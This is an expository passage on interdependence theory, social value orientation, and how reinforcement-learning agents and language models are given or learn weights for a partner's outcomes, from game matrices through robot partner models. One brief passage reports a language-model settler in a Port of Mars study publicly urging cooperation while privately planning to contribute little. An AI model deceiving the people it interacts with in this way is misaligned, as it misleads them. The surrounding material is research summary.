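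Perceptions vary with the person as well as the situation. When 330 Dutch participants each described situations on two occasions, the occasion accounted for about 86 per cent of the reliable variation in perceived power, 60 per cent for conflict and 49 per cent for mutual dependence. The rest was stable across occasions. Some of that stability must come from people's circumstances rather than their outlook. For example, someone with a domineering boss will keep reporting that they have little power.

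Recollections also over-represent memorable events. To capture more ordinary interactions, Columbus, Molho and colleagues used experience sampling in *Interdependence and cooperation in daily life*, asking people to report on their interactions as the days went by. In one study, 139 romantic couples reported on 6,766 situations, and a second study followed 284 individuals. In their review, Columbus and Molho describe perceived conflict of interests as particularly harmful to people's willingness to help each other.

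### Four games

The organisational psychologist Nir Halevy and his colleagues asked people to represent conflicts as matrices. If each of two players has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible matrices, but more than 70 per cent of people produced one of the same four. The table gives one player's ranking of the outcomes in each game, and the other player's ranking is the mirror image.

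| | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only I cooperate | Both compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Stag hunt (assurance)** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Maximising difference** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the game of chicken, each player wants the other to back down, but a collision is the worst result for both. In the maximising difference game, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and the only reason to compete is to get more than the other player.

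Halevy told Krakovsky (2013) that two assumptions explain why so few games recur. People assume that they do better when the other side cooperates, and unless they learn otherwise, they assume that the other side's priorities match their own. These assumptions are enough to produce the table. If both players rank the outcomes alike, 24 matrices remain. If each player also always does better with a cooperative partner than with a competitive one, ranks 3 and 4 must fall in the first two columns and ranks 1 and 2 in the last two, which leaves four matrices.

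In *Constructing Conflict Templates*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Steinmann (2026) repeated the test with 268 people who made up their own conflicts. Only 12.7 per cent matched one of the four rankings exactly, but 50.7 per cent produced a matrix with the same strategic structure as one of them. Steinmann compared this with a chance rate of 4 in 78, the number of strategically distinct games, but that baseline is too low. About one in eight matrices filled at random has two equilibria in which each player settles on one action, as the stag hunt and chicken do. Even so, 41 per cent of participants produced a stag hunt or chicken, so people do seem to favour certain structures, though less strongly than Halevy's figure implies.

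Stag hunts were by far the most common game, with 87, compared with 10 prisoner's dilemmas. People who ranked written descriptions of the outcomes produced more harmonious and less symmetrical games than those who filled in numbers. About half of those given an empty matrix did not follow the instruction to use each number from 1 to 4 once. Many people evidently do not think of a situation as a ranked matrix, and some of the structure in their answers comes from the form they fill in.

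Gerpott and colleagues object that people differed widely in how much conflict and power they saw even in the same prisoner's dilemma, and that continuous scales capture this better than four categories. Steinmann notes that the four games also cannot represent one party having more power than the other. The two accounts can both be right, since every matrix has a position on the scales and a person might picture a game while judging its details on a continuous scale. Nobody has yet tested the accounts directly against each other.

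Other people can help make a person's perception of a situation come true. In surveys of employees that Halevy described to Krakovsky, about 15 per cent said they did best by competing while the other person cooperated. Over 12 weeks these employees met more hostility at work, and people who met more hostility came to hold more competitive views. Halevy also said there is no settled way to determine which game two parties are "really" playing. An agent can therefore only estimate the true matrix, except in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the outcomes.

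### What players know about each other

Martin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013), in *A Description–Experience Gap in Social Interactions*, kept the outcomes fixed and varied what players knew about them. At Carnegie Mellon University, 240 people played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Both players gained 1 point if they cooperated and lost 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 10 and the cooperator lost 10. Players received $10 plus one cent per point.

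Each of the four conditions had 30 pairs of players. In the first, players saw their own actions and points, and the instructions did not mention another player. In the second, they knew that another person's choices affected their points, but did not see that person's actions or points. In the third, they also saw the other person's action and points after every round. In the fourth, they could also see the full matrix throughout.

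| Condition | Cooperation | Both cooperated | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Pair's total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own results only** | 21% | 6% | 27% | −232 |
| **Knew of the other player** | 21% | 6% | 22% | −220 |
| **Saw the other's actions and points** | 31% | 20% | 47% | −149 |
| **Also saw the full matrix** | 43% | 34% | 57% | −54 |

Knowing that another person was involved made no difference on its own. Cooperation started at similar levels in every condition, then fell by about 2 percentage points every 25 rounds in the first two and rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points in the others. The payoffs explain the decline. When the other player cooperates 21 per cent of the time, cooperating loses 7.7 points a round on average and defecting gains 1.3, so a player who learns only from her own points will learn to defect. More information made players more likely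 to return cooperation, but hardly changed how they responded to defection. They defected in return about 80 per cent of the time in every condition.

These results do not show that knowing a partner's outcomes causes cooperation. The third condition introduced information about the partner's actions and points at the same time, so either could have been responsible. Martin and colleagues also did not assign people to conditions at random, although they spread the conditions over the course of the study. The evidence that seeing the matrix increases cooperation is weaker than the evidence for the other effects. Individuals cooperated reliably more when they saw it, but two players who respond to each other for 200 rounds are not independent observations. When Martin and colleagues compared pairs instead, the difference between 20 and 34 per cent mutual cooperation could have been due to chance.

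The size of the effect is still surprising, because the game's correspondence is about −0.98, close to pure opposition. Suppose a player values her own points plus w times her partner's. If the partner cooperates, she prefers to cooperate when 1 + w > 10 − 10w, which means w > 9/11, or about 0.82. The threshold is the same if the partner defects. So in a single round, a player would cooperate only if she cared about her partner's points nearly as much as her own.

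The Carnegie Mellon group later built a cognitive model of such play in which w changes with experience. This can explain why the same two people defect early on and cooperate later in an unchanged game, which a fixed weight cannot. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as a partner proves reliable, it crosses the threshold and the player starts to cooperate.

A player could make the same switch out of calculation, without any change in her concern for her partner. Cooperating loses her 9 points now, and her partner's cooperation gains her 11 in the next round, so over two rounds she benefits from cooperating if it makes her partner at least 82 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The average player who had the matrix was only 34 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a partner's cooperation than after a defection, but players varied widely, and someone with an unusually responsive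 partner could have cooperated out of self-interest. An agent watching her choices would find it hard to tell whether she had come to care about her partner or to expect something in return. Her choice in a round she knew to be the last would show the difference, because only a player who cared about her partner would still have a reason to cooperate.

### A stag hunt mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma

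An agent that knows the true matrix can still mispredict a person who sees a different one. Take the stag hunt with its original values, 5 each for a shared stag and 3 for a hare. Suppose the human partner believes that a hunter who slips away while the other waits for the stag has all the hares to himself and gets 6. She has one number wrong for each party, and the matrix she sees is a prisoner's dilemma:

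| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

The agent has hunted stag reliably, and its partner is 90 per cent sure that it will do so again. Using the true matrix, the agent calculates that stag is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her and hare is worth 3, so it predicts that she will hunt stag. But she believes that hare is worth 6 if the agent hunts stag and 3 if it doesn't, which gives hare an expected value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7. She hunts hare, and the agent gets nothing. More reassurance would not have helped, because even if she were certain that the agent would hunt stag, she would expect 6 from hare and 5 from stag.

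The agent may then also misjudge her character. Suppose she was certain that it would hunt stag. In the true matrix, she gave up 2 to deprive the agent of 5, which makes sense only if her weight on its outcome is below −0.4, so she looks spiteful. But in the matrix she sees, she would choose the hare at any weight below 0.2, so she may be mildly well disposed towards the agent. A designer who wants to measure how much people care about their partners therefore has to find out first what outcomes they perceive.

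Her mistake can also survive long experience. If the agent gives up on her and hunts hares too, both get 3, as her matrix led her to expect, and she never encounters the outcome she is wrong about. She will discover the error only if she hunts hare while the agent hunts stag and she gets 3 instead of the 6 she expected. The agent then loses the 3 it would have got from a hare. If she changes her mind as a result, each shared stag brings the agent 2 more than a hare would, so it makes up the loss by the second one. Telling her the true figure would avoid the loss, but she might not believe it, because she can see that the agent gains if she hunts stag.

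## Social value orientation: the weight given to the partner's outcomes

A person's social value orientation (SVO) is the weight w that she gives to her partner's outcomes relative to her own. Psychologists usually state it as an angle. On a graph with her own outcome on the horizontal axis and her partner's on the vertical axis, the angle is the direction in which she would most like to move. At 0° she wants only her own outcome to rise, at 45° she wants both to rise equally, and at 90° she wants only her partner's to rise. At a negative angle she will give up some of her own outcome to make her partner worse off. The weight is the tangent of the angle, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to about 27°.

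Several of the transformations that Wagner and Arkin's robot chose between are points on this scale. Adding the two outcomes corresponds to 45°, and seeking the largest lead over the partner corresponds to −45°. Seeking the smallest gap between the two outcomes has no single angle, because someone who wants equality hopes her partner will gain when he is behind and lose when he is ahead.

### The slider measure

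In 2011 Murphy and two colleagues published the slider measure, a questionnaire for finding a person's angle. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, set out its six main questions. Each question offers nine ways to divide points between oneself and another participant. In one, the options run from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. In another, one's own share is always 85 and the other person's ranges from 85 down to 15. The researcher averages the six amounts a person keeps and the six she gives, and calculates:

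SVO = arctan((average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50))

Someone who cares only about her own points takes 100 in three of the questions and 85 in the other three, an average of 92.5. Where her share is always 85, she has no reason to prefer any option. If she is as generous as possible there, the other person averages 55.8 and her score is arctan(5.8 / 42.5), or 7.8°. If she is as mean as possible, her score is −7.8°. The same arithmetic gives the scores of people who pursue other aims perfectly:

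| Group | Range of scores | Aim | Score if pursued perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | above 57.15° | the most for the other person | 61.4° |
| **Prosocial** | 22.45° to 57.15° | the largest total | 37.1° to 52.9° |
| **Individualistic** | −12.04° to 22.45° | the most for oneself | −7.8° to 7.8° |
| **Competitive** | below −12.04° | the largest lead | −16.3° |

Each boundary lies halfway between the perfect scores on either side of it.

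A designer cannot convert a score directly into a weight. The nine options in each question lie almost on a straight line, so a person with a fixed weight usually chooses one end or the other, and her score jumps when her weight crosses a threshold. Someone with a weight of 1/3 has a true angle of 18.4° but scores 7.8°, because she gives the same answers as a selfish person who is generous when it doesn't reduce her own payoff. Someone with a weight of 0.6 has a true angle of 31.0° but scores 37.1°.

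The score also fails to separate a wish for equality from a wish for the largest total. A person who always chooses the most equal division scores 37.5°, which puts her among those who want the largest total. In the human sample that Saponara and colleagues used, 29 per cent of participants had one of the two most common scores, 35° and 37° after rounding. Many of these people may have wanted equality rather than a larger total, and an agent built to act like them would need a different formula for each motive.

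### Orientation and cooperation in people

Balliet and two colleagues pooled the experiments on orientation and cooperation in a 2009 meta-analysis, and Pletzer and colleagues published another in 2018 that also considered what people expect others to do. Saponara and colleagues cite both as evidence of a broad consensus that orientation is associated with cooperation in social dilemmas, where self-interest conflicts with the interest of the group. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) goes further, citing a 2020 study by Thielmann and colleagues for the claim that orientation has the strongest correlation with people's decisions in these dilemmas.

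A correlation across many people gives little information about what one person will do in one game. That person's choice also depends on what they expect their partner to do. In a stag hunt, even a player who values her partner's outcome as much as her own will hunt hare if she thinks he is unlikely enough to hunt stag.

### A weighted sum

The simplest way to build an orientation into an agent is to have it maximise a weighted sum:

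effective outcome = cos θ × own outcome + sin θ × partner's outcome

Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023) train agents on this formula in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. When an agent has more than one partner, they use the average of the partners' outcomes. For angles θ between −90° and 90°, an agent that maximises the formula makes the same choices as one that maximises its own outcome plus w times its partner's, where w = tan θ.

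In the running prisoner's dilemma example, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so the agent prefers to cooperate if w is above 2/3, an angle of about 33.7°. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent prefers to cooperate if w is above 1/4, or about 14.0°. The agent therefore defects whatever its partner does if its angle is below 14.0°, and always cooperates if its angle is above 33.7°.

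Between these angles, each party does best by doing the opposite of the other. With a weight of 0.5, the agent's effective outcomes are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1.5 |

These outcomes have the same order as in the game of chicken, so the agent defects if its partner cooperates and cooperates if its partner defects. The agent loses less, and its partner gains more, when it cooperates with a defector: it loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, compared with a loss of 2 and a gain of 3 when it cooperates with a cooperator.

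People tend to do the reverse, as Martin and colleagues' players did when they could see each other's choices. No fixed weight produces that pattern in a single round of the running game, because the weight would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4.

Using slider scores as angles can lead an agent to make wrong predictions in this game. The two people with weights of 1/3 and 0.6 both fall inside the middle range, so they should play the same way. But their scores of 7.8° and 37.1° fall on opposite sides of that range, so an agent that used the scores as angles would predict that the first person always defects and the second always cooperates.

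In the stag hunt, a larger weight makes an agent more willing to risk hunting stag, but hunting hare together remains an equilibrium at any finite weight. Hunting stag is the better choice if the probability that the partner hunts stag is above 0.6 / (1 + w). This threshold approaches 0 as the angle approaches 90°.

### A penalty for missing a target

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different formula under the same name. Their agent has a target angle, which describes how it would like rewards to be divided. It compares this with the actual angle, arctan(average reward of the others / own reward), and pays a penalty for any difference:

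effective outcome = own outcome − k × |target angle − actual angle|

The constant k sets how strong the penalty is. In the prisoner's dilemma with a target of 45°, the agent pays nothing when both parties cooperate or both defect, because their outcomes are equal. When only one of them defects, the actual angle is 0° or 90°, which misses the target by 45°. If that costs 3 points, the agent's effective outcomes are:

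| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −3 |
| **Agent defects** | 2 | 1 |

This agent cooperates with a cooperator and defects on a defector, which no agent with a fixed weighted sum can do. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, like the stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is stable once the penalty for missing by 45° exceeds 2 points, but mutual defection remains stable however large the penalty, because an agent that cooperates alone loses its 1 point and incurs the penalty as well. With a penalty of 3, the agent should cooperate only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its partner will. A larger penalty lowers this threshold towards 50 per cent, but never below it.

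Two agents labelled 45° can therefore play the same game differently. An agent with a weighted sum cooperates whatever its partner does, while the choice of an agent with a penalty depends on whether it trusts its partner to cooperate. The two agents also treat inequality differently. If each gets 3 points either way and can choose whether its partner gets 3 or 10, the agent with the weighted sum chooses 10 and the agent with the penalty chooses 3.

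At a target of 90°, the formulas give more similar results. A penalty of more than 2 points for missing the target by 45° makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does.

If every outcome doubles, the temptation to defect doubles too, but the penalty stays the same because it depends on the ratio between the parties' outcomes. A designer therefore has to choose k again for each environment, as McKee and colleagues did.

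### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues tested whether a group does better when its members have different orientations, using two computer games in which five players each earn a point for every apple they collect. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only while others remain nearby, so taking the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear pollution from a river. In both games, players can also give up a little of their own score to fine each other.

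Each population had 30 agents, and the program drew five of them for each episode. McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations per game, four each at targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, drawing each agent's target from a bell curve with a mean between 15° and 75°. The table shows the group's average total reward, followed by an equality score from 0 (one agent receives everything) to 1 (all receive the same).

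| Population | HarvestPatch total | Equality | Cleanup total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform, 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **Uniform, 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **Uniform, 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, mean 15°** | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| **Mixed, mean 30°** | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| **Mixed, mean 45°** | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| **Mixed, mean 60°** | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
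| **Mixed, mean 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. Most served the group while a few collected the apples. Even when every agent wants the others to have the reward, someone has to take it, and some agents came to specialise in doing so. Kelley and Thibaut anticipated this problem in 1978, when they observed that in many situations, if one person acts for the other's benefit, the other does better by following his own given outcomes than by being equally selfless.

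McKee and colleagues compared populations by the median agent's return, to account for both efficiency and equality. In HarvestPatch, the median return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

These figures do not establish that diversity caused the mixed populations' advantage. Much of it could come from a high average orientation that stops short of pure altruism. The best mixed populations had means of 60° and 75°, and McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at either angle. They trained both kinds at 45°, where the total in HarvestPatch was 764 for mixed populations and 666 for uniform ones. That difference is well within the variation between mixed populations (a standard deviation of 236). In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing at that angle, and returns were less equal in the mixed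 ones. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of target angles was associated with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but had no reliable effect in Cleanup.

There is better evidence that the target influences behaviour. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, kept further away from others while harvesting, and cleared more pollution. They also tended to start cleaning before apples became scarce. The target can therefore be used to adjust behaviour, although the agents ended up somewhat more selfish than their targets specified.

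### Other games, and learned orientations

Madhushani and colleagues tried the weighted sum in a stag hunt, a game of chicken and a prisoner's dilemma with the same outcomes as the running example. Their agents moved around a map collecting green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection, and when two agents met, the mixes they had collected determined their outcomes. Four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° learned to collect distinctly different mixes in all three games, while four agents without an orientation learned similar ones. In a fourth game, five players chose among mushrooms that benefited the eater, the others or everyone. Agents with low or negative angles ate the kind that benefited only the eater, and sometimes another kind that slightly lowered the eater's own outcome and destroyed food.

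Next, Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish newcomer against these varied partners, hoping that it would learn to adapt to strangers. In the stag hunt it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. In chicken it tended to do the opposite of its partner, which is the right response there. In the prisoner's dilemma it always defected, because no partner's cooperation depended on what it did. None of the four angles lies between the thresholds of 14.0° and 33.7° worked out above, so two of the partners had reason always to defect and two had reason always to cooperate, and a selfish agent does best by defecting on both kinds.

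They then tested the newcomer with unfamiliar partners, some of whom copied its last move. The table compares it with an agent that had trained against selfish partners, on a scale where 0 is the worst performance and 1 the best:

| | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| **Chicken** | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.738 | 0.777 |
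| **Mushrooms** | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Variety helped slightly in two games and hurt in the other two. These results are averages over only three training runs, so they give little reason to prefer varied orientations as a general training method.

A designer may also not know which orientations a task needs. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) let agents learn this with a method called RESVO. Each agent learns what share of its reward to give each of the others, who then learn from what they receive. For example, an agent might learn from 0.6 of its own reward plus 0.2 of each of two partners' rewards. Each agent sees how the shares it gives change the recipients' behaviour, then adjusts them to increase its own reward from the environment. The designer specifies roughly how many different roles the group should have.

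In one test, two of three players had to pull a lever so that the third could leave through a door and collect 10 points. Agents trained with RESVO settled into stable roles, while those trained with two other methods needed about four times as much experience to reach a solution. In Cleanup with ten players, RESVO agents earned about twice as much as agents trained with LIO, a method in which agents reward and punish each other. RESVO's performance fell considerably when the designer's guess at the number of roles was far off.

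"Orientation" has a different meaning in RESVO than in the slider measure, where a person's weight expresses her concern for someone else. In RESVO, an agent chooses how much the recipient will value the agent's reward, and it does so for its own benefit. The shares of reward work as incentives, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the agents stopped sharing once they had learned to cooperate.

### How people respond to the setting

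The orientation a designer chooses also changes how people treat an agent. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three studies in which 501 people played Coins, a game in which each player has a colour. Collecting any coin gives a player 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. If an agent weights both players equally, taking such a coin is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Agents with an orientation of 45° learned to leave these coins alone, and agents at 0° took coins of both colours.

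People rated the 45° agents as much warmer. In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next with it or alone. Each step up in perceived warmth about doubled the odds that they would choose to play with the agent again. Their impressions of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their scores did.

Some players also described taking advantage of the considerate agents. One called their partner "easy to pick on", and others said they felt guilty about taking the agent's coins. The considerate agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, so their training didn't teach them to deal with a partner who exploits their restraint.

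### Language models on a Mars settlement

Later researchers gave orientations to language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A designer can do this with a sentence of instructions, without training the model. Such an experiment might show that the angle can be used to control the model's behaviour, that a model given a person's profile acts as that person would, or that the model has a stable orientation of its own. Evidence for one claim need not support the others.

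Slumbers and colleagues used Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers divide their time between earning points for themselves and maintaining their settlement's shared infrastructure. If the infrastructure fails, everybody loses. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, played all five settlers for up to nine rounds. The instructions explained social value orientation and gave each settler an angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°.

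The angle clearly changed what the model did. The settler at −15° spent an average of 3 blocks of time per round on maintenance and finished with 10 points, while the one at 60° spent 7 and finished with 4. When a settler could claim points in a way that harmed the settlement, the one at −15° did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the one at 60°. In one game, the settler at −15° was the leader and told the others that the port's health came first, while privately planning to contribute as little as possible.

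The case for treating the settlers as models of people is weaker. Settlements survived in 81 per cent of games, well above the rate in recent games with people, and Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a cooperative tendency that the instructions cannot fully override. They had no human results by orientation for this game, so they compared people and models described by their cultural outlook, such as whether they valued personal achievement or the community. The models matched the order in which the four human groups claimed harmful points. But the human groups spent almost the same amount on maintenance, between 47.5 and 52.5 blocks, while the models ranged from 13 to 34. The model seems to have exaggerated the differences implied by the descriptions.

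### Language models with human profiles

Saponara and colleagues had the human data needed for a closer comparison. Their participants had completed the slider measure and played a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. A player who stops takes three quarters of the pot and leaves the rest to the other player. If nobody stops in six turns, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" version (164 participants) and 140 points in the "fair-end" version (162 participants).

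If both players are selfish and reason backwards, the first player stops on the first turn in both versions, taking 30 and leaving 10. The last player would rather take 180 than 140 or nothing, so the player before would rather stop and take 150 than be left with 60, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn.

A concern for the other player changes this. Suppose a player gives the other's outcomes a weight of w and expects the other to stop on the next turn. On the first turn, stopping gives her 30 and the other player 10, while passing gives her 20 and the other player 60, so she passes if w is above 0.2. On the next four turns, the thresholds are about 0.43, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.69. The weighted sum therefore predicts that players with higher orientations will pass more often, and that players will become more likely to stop as the pot grows.

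Four of the eight language models came from OpenAI, two from Alibaba, one from Meta and one from Google. Saponara and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and read the probability of stopping directly from the probabilities each model gave to its possible answers. They asked the models either to choose as a participant or to predict a participant's choice.

Without a profile, the models differed widely, and most were far more predictable than people. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third turn onwards. The game's ending influenced people but had little effect on most models.

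Saponara and colleagues then gave each model the slider answers of people in the sample, along with the resulting angle and its label, and told it to act accordingly. They did this for 56 profiles and averaged the results, weighting each profile by how common it was. The error in the table is the average difference between the model's and people's probability of stopping.

| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
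|---|---|---|
| **Average error without profiles** | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| **Average error with profiles** | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| **Average reduction per model** | 25% | 36% |
| **Models closer to people than random choice** | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The last row shows a baseline player who stops with 50 per cent probability on every turn. In the zero-end game, six of the eight models were further from people than this baseline, even with profiles. The best results were much better, with errors of about 0.1 for Qwen3.5-27B in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the fair-end game.

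Some of the improvement may come from averaging alone. A model that always stops has a large error wherever people are divided. If different profiles lead it to give different answers, their average will be closer to that of a divided group, even if the model matches the answers to the wrong people. The profiles pushed choices in the expected direction. On the third turn of the fair-end game, the curve that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models puts the probability of stopping at about 78 per cent for a profile of 0° and 35 per cent for one of 37°. But the error measure compares only group averages. Testing whether a profile helps a model predict the person it describes would require comparing the model's choices with that person's own.

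A close fit does not require a good understanding of the game either. GPT-5.4 Mini produced the best fit in the fair-end game, but it was one of three models with less than a 23 per cent chance of correctly answering every question in a test of the rules.

These results suggest that the angle is useful for controlling simulated players, at least in some models, but that it represents people inconsistently. There is even less evidence that the models have stable orientations of their own. When Saponara and colleagues gave them the slider measure without a profile, their scores showed no relation to how they played the centipede games by default. The scores also changed with the wording. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 appeared self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Reversing the order of the nine options, without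 changing the possible divisions of points, lowered the models' scores on average, but it moved GPT-5.4's score in the opposite direction from those of Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano. A designer who wants a language model to give a partner's outcomes a particular weight therefore has to specify that weight and check the resulting behaviour in the task itself, because a questionnaire score is a poor guide to both the weight and the behaviour.

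## The partner model: learning what the partner stands to gain

In the examples so far, somebody supplied the partner's outcomes. A robot that works with a stranger has to learn them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities first among the abilities needed for cooperation. A partner model covers incentives and capabilities. It is an agent's stored estimate of what its partner can do and what the partner gains from each pair of actions.

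### Wagner's algorithm

In 2009, Wagner published a method for building partner models. Each model has three parts. Features such as height, hair colour and the tools a person carries let the robot recognise her. An action model lists what she can do, and a utility function gives the value of each outcome to her. In a disaster area, for example, a police officer might value limiting access at 1, directing traffic at 0 and searching for victims at −1. The robot also has a model of its own actions and outcomes, and this model varies with the environment.

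Each interaction has six steps:

1. The robot looks up its own model for the surroundings. It then searches a database for the partner model that shares the most features with the person in front of it. At first the database contains only a copy of the robot's model of itself.
2. It lists both parties' actions along the sides of an empty matrix and fills in each cell from the two utility functions.
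3. It chooses the action that offers it the most, and predicts that the partner will choose in the same way.
4. It acts, then registers what the partner did and what outcome each of them received.
5. If the partner did something unexpected, the robot records the action and its outcome. If it predicted the action correctly but not the outcome, it corrects the outcome. It also corrects errors in its own outcomes.
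6. It deletes any partner action that the partner uses too rarely.

Deleting the partner's unused actions can also improve the robot's choices, because it removes outcomes that the partner will never help to produce. A robot that seeks the largest number in its matrix might otherwise aim for one of those outcomes.

Wagner demonstrated the method with a real robot in a small maze, with mock victims in one branch and hazards in another. The robot preferred to save victims, while a person playing a firefighter preferred to contain hazards, and they succeeded only if they did the same job. The robot first assumed that the firefighter shared its preference, so it went to the victims. After learning what the firefighter had done, it went to the hazards the next time.

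He measured accuracy in two simulated experiments. In one, the robot worked with a doctor in five environments: a flat, a museum, a rehabilitation suite, a prison and a disaster area. In the other, it met police officers, firefighters, doctors and ordinary citizens in the disaster area. The accuracy score averages the share of the model's entries that are correct and the share of the true entries that the model contains. Suppose the model contains all three of a doctor's actions but still lists the robot's own four. Three of its seven entries are correct and no true entry is missing, so it scores (3/7 + 1) / 2, or about 0.71. Deleting the four surplus actions raises the score to 1, which explains why accuracy jumped after the eleventh interaction.

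| After 20 interactions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Outcomes independent of the other party's action** | 100% |
| **Dependent outcomes, doctor in five environments** | 64% |
| **Dependent outcomes, four kinds of partner** | 63% |
| **Partner acting at random (actions only)** | 68% |

The two rows for dependent outcomes refer only to the utility function. Wagner's graph gives 54 per cent for the first row, but his text gives 64. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the robot had to keep good records but did not have to infer anything from behaviour. The partner followed a script with fixed preferences, and after each interaction the robot asked aloud what the partner had done and what outcome the partner had received.

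### Assuming that the partner is like oneself

A robot that has no information about its partner can start by modelling her as a copy of itself, and Halevy's work suggests that people do much the same. But a robot differs from a person more than two people usually differ from each other. A robot that loses nothing by waiting will at first assume that its partner loses nothing either. It will correct this mistake only if it finds out what she loses by waiting, and Wagner acknowledges that perceiving a partner's outcomes is difficult. He suggests starting where they are easy to obtain, as when a therapy robot can ask a patient whether an exercise hurts.

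The database creates a similar problem once it contains other people. The robot compares eight features and weights them equally. Suppose a new firefighter has the same sex, height, age, weight, hair colour and eye colour as a doctor in the database, but carries the same axe and oxygen mask as a firefighter in the database. She matches the doctor on six features and the firefighter on two, so the robot assumes she has the doctor's preferences.

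### Assuming that the robot makes no difference

When the partner does something unfamiliar, the robot sees her outcome for only one of its own actions. Wagner's algorithm then records that outcome for its other actions too. He calls this the action independence assumption, and it explains the low accuracy when outcomes were dependent.

The assumption can keep the robot from learning the human's actual outcomes. In the toxic spill with four victims and three hazards, rescuing together is worth 4 to the human and rescuing alone is worth nothing. If the robot is cleaning when it first sees the human rescue, and it has no entry for that action, it records that rescuing is worth 0 to the human whatever the robot does. If it then adds the two parties' outcomes, as Wagner and Arkin's procedure requires here, it values rescuing together at 2 + 0 = 2 and cleaning together, as before, at 4.5. It therefore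 keeps cleaning, the human rescues alone and gets 0 again, and the record appears to be right.

If all of the partner's actions are unfamiliar, the robot will calculate that her degree of dependence is 0. It has then assumed the quantity that the matrix is supposed to measure. Wagner mentions the alternative of assuming that the partner receives the same outcome as the robot, which sets correspondence to +1, as though the two had identical interests. He regards both assumptions as placeholders and considers them equally valid, but they would lead a robot to treat its partner very differently. A safer method would be to fill in only the cell that the robot has observed, mark the others as unknown, and try them when a mistake would do little harm.

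### Working backwards from behaviour

People can't always say what an outcome is worth to them, so a robot may have to work it out from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is maximising, given its behaviour and its environment. Ng and Russell introduced it, and Wagner suggests it as a way to make his method less sensitive to noise. Economists have long studied a similar problem in revealed preference theory. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes a version for several interacting agents, called inverse game theory.

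Each choice the partner makes gives the robot an inequality between her possible rewards. If she cooperates when she expects the robot to cooperate, then mutual cooperation must be worth at least as much to her as defecting while the robot cooperates. Values of 3 and 2 satisfy this inequality, but so do 100 and 0. If her actions have later consequences, the inequalities compare expected totals of present and future reward.

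Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why many reward functions fit the same behaviour:

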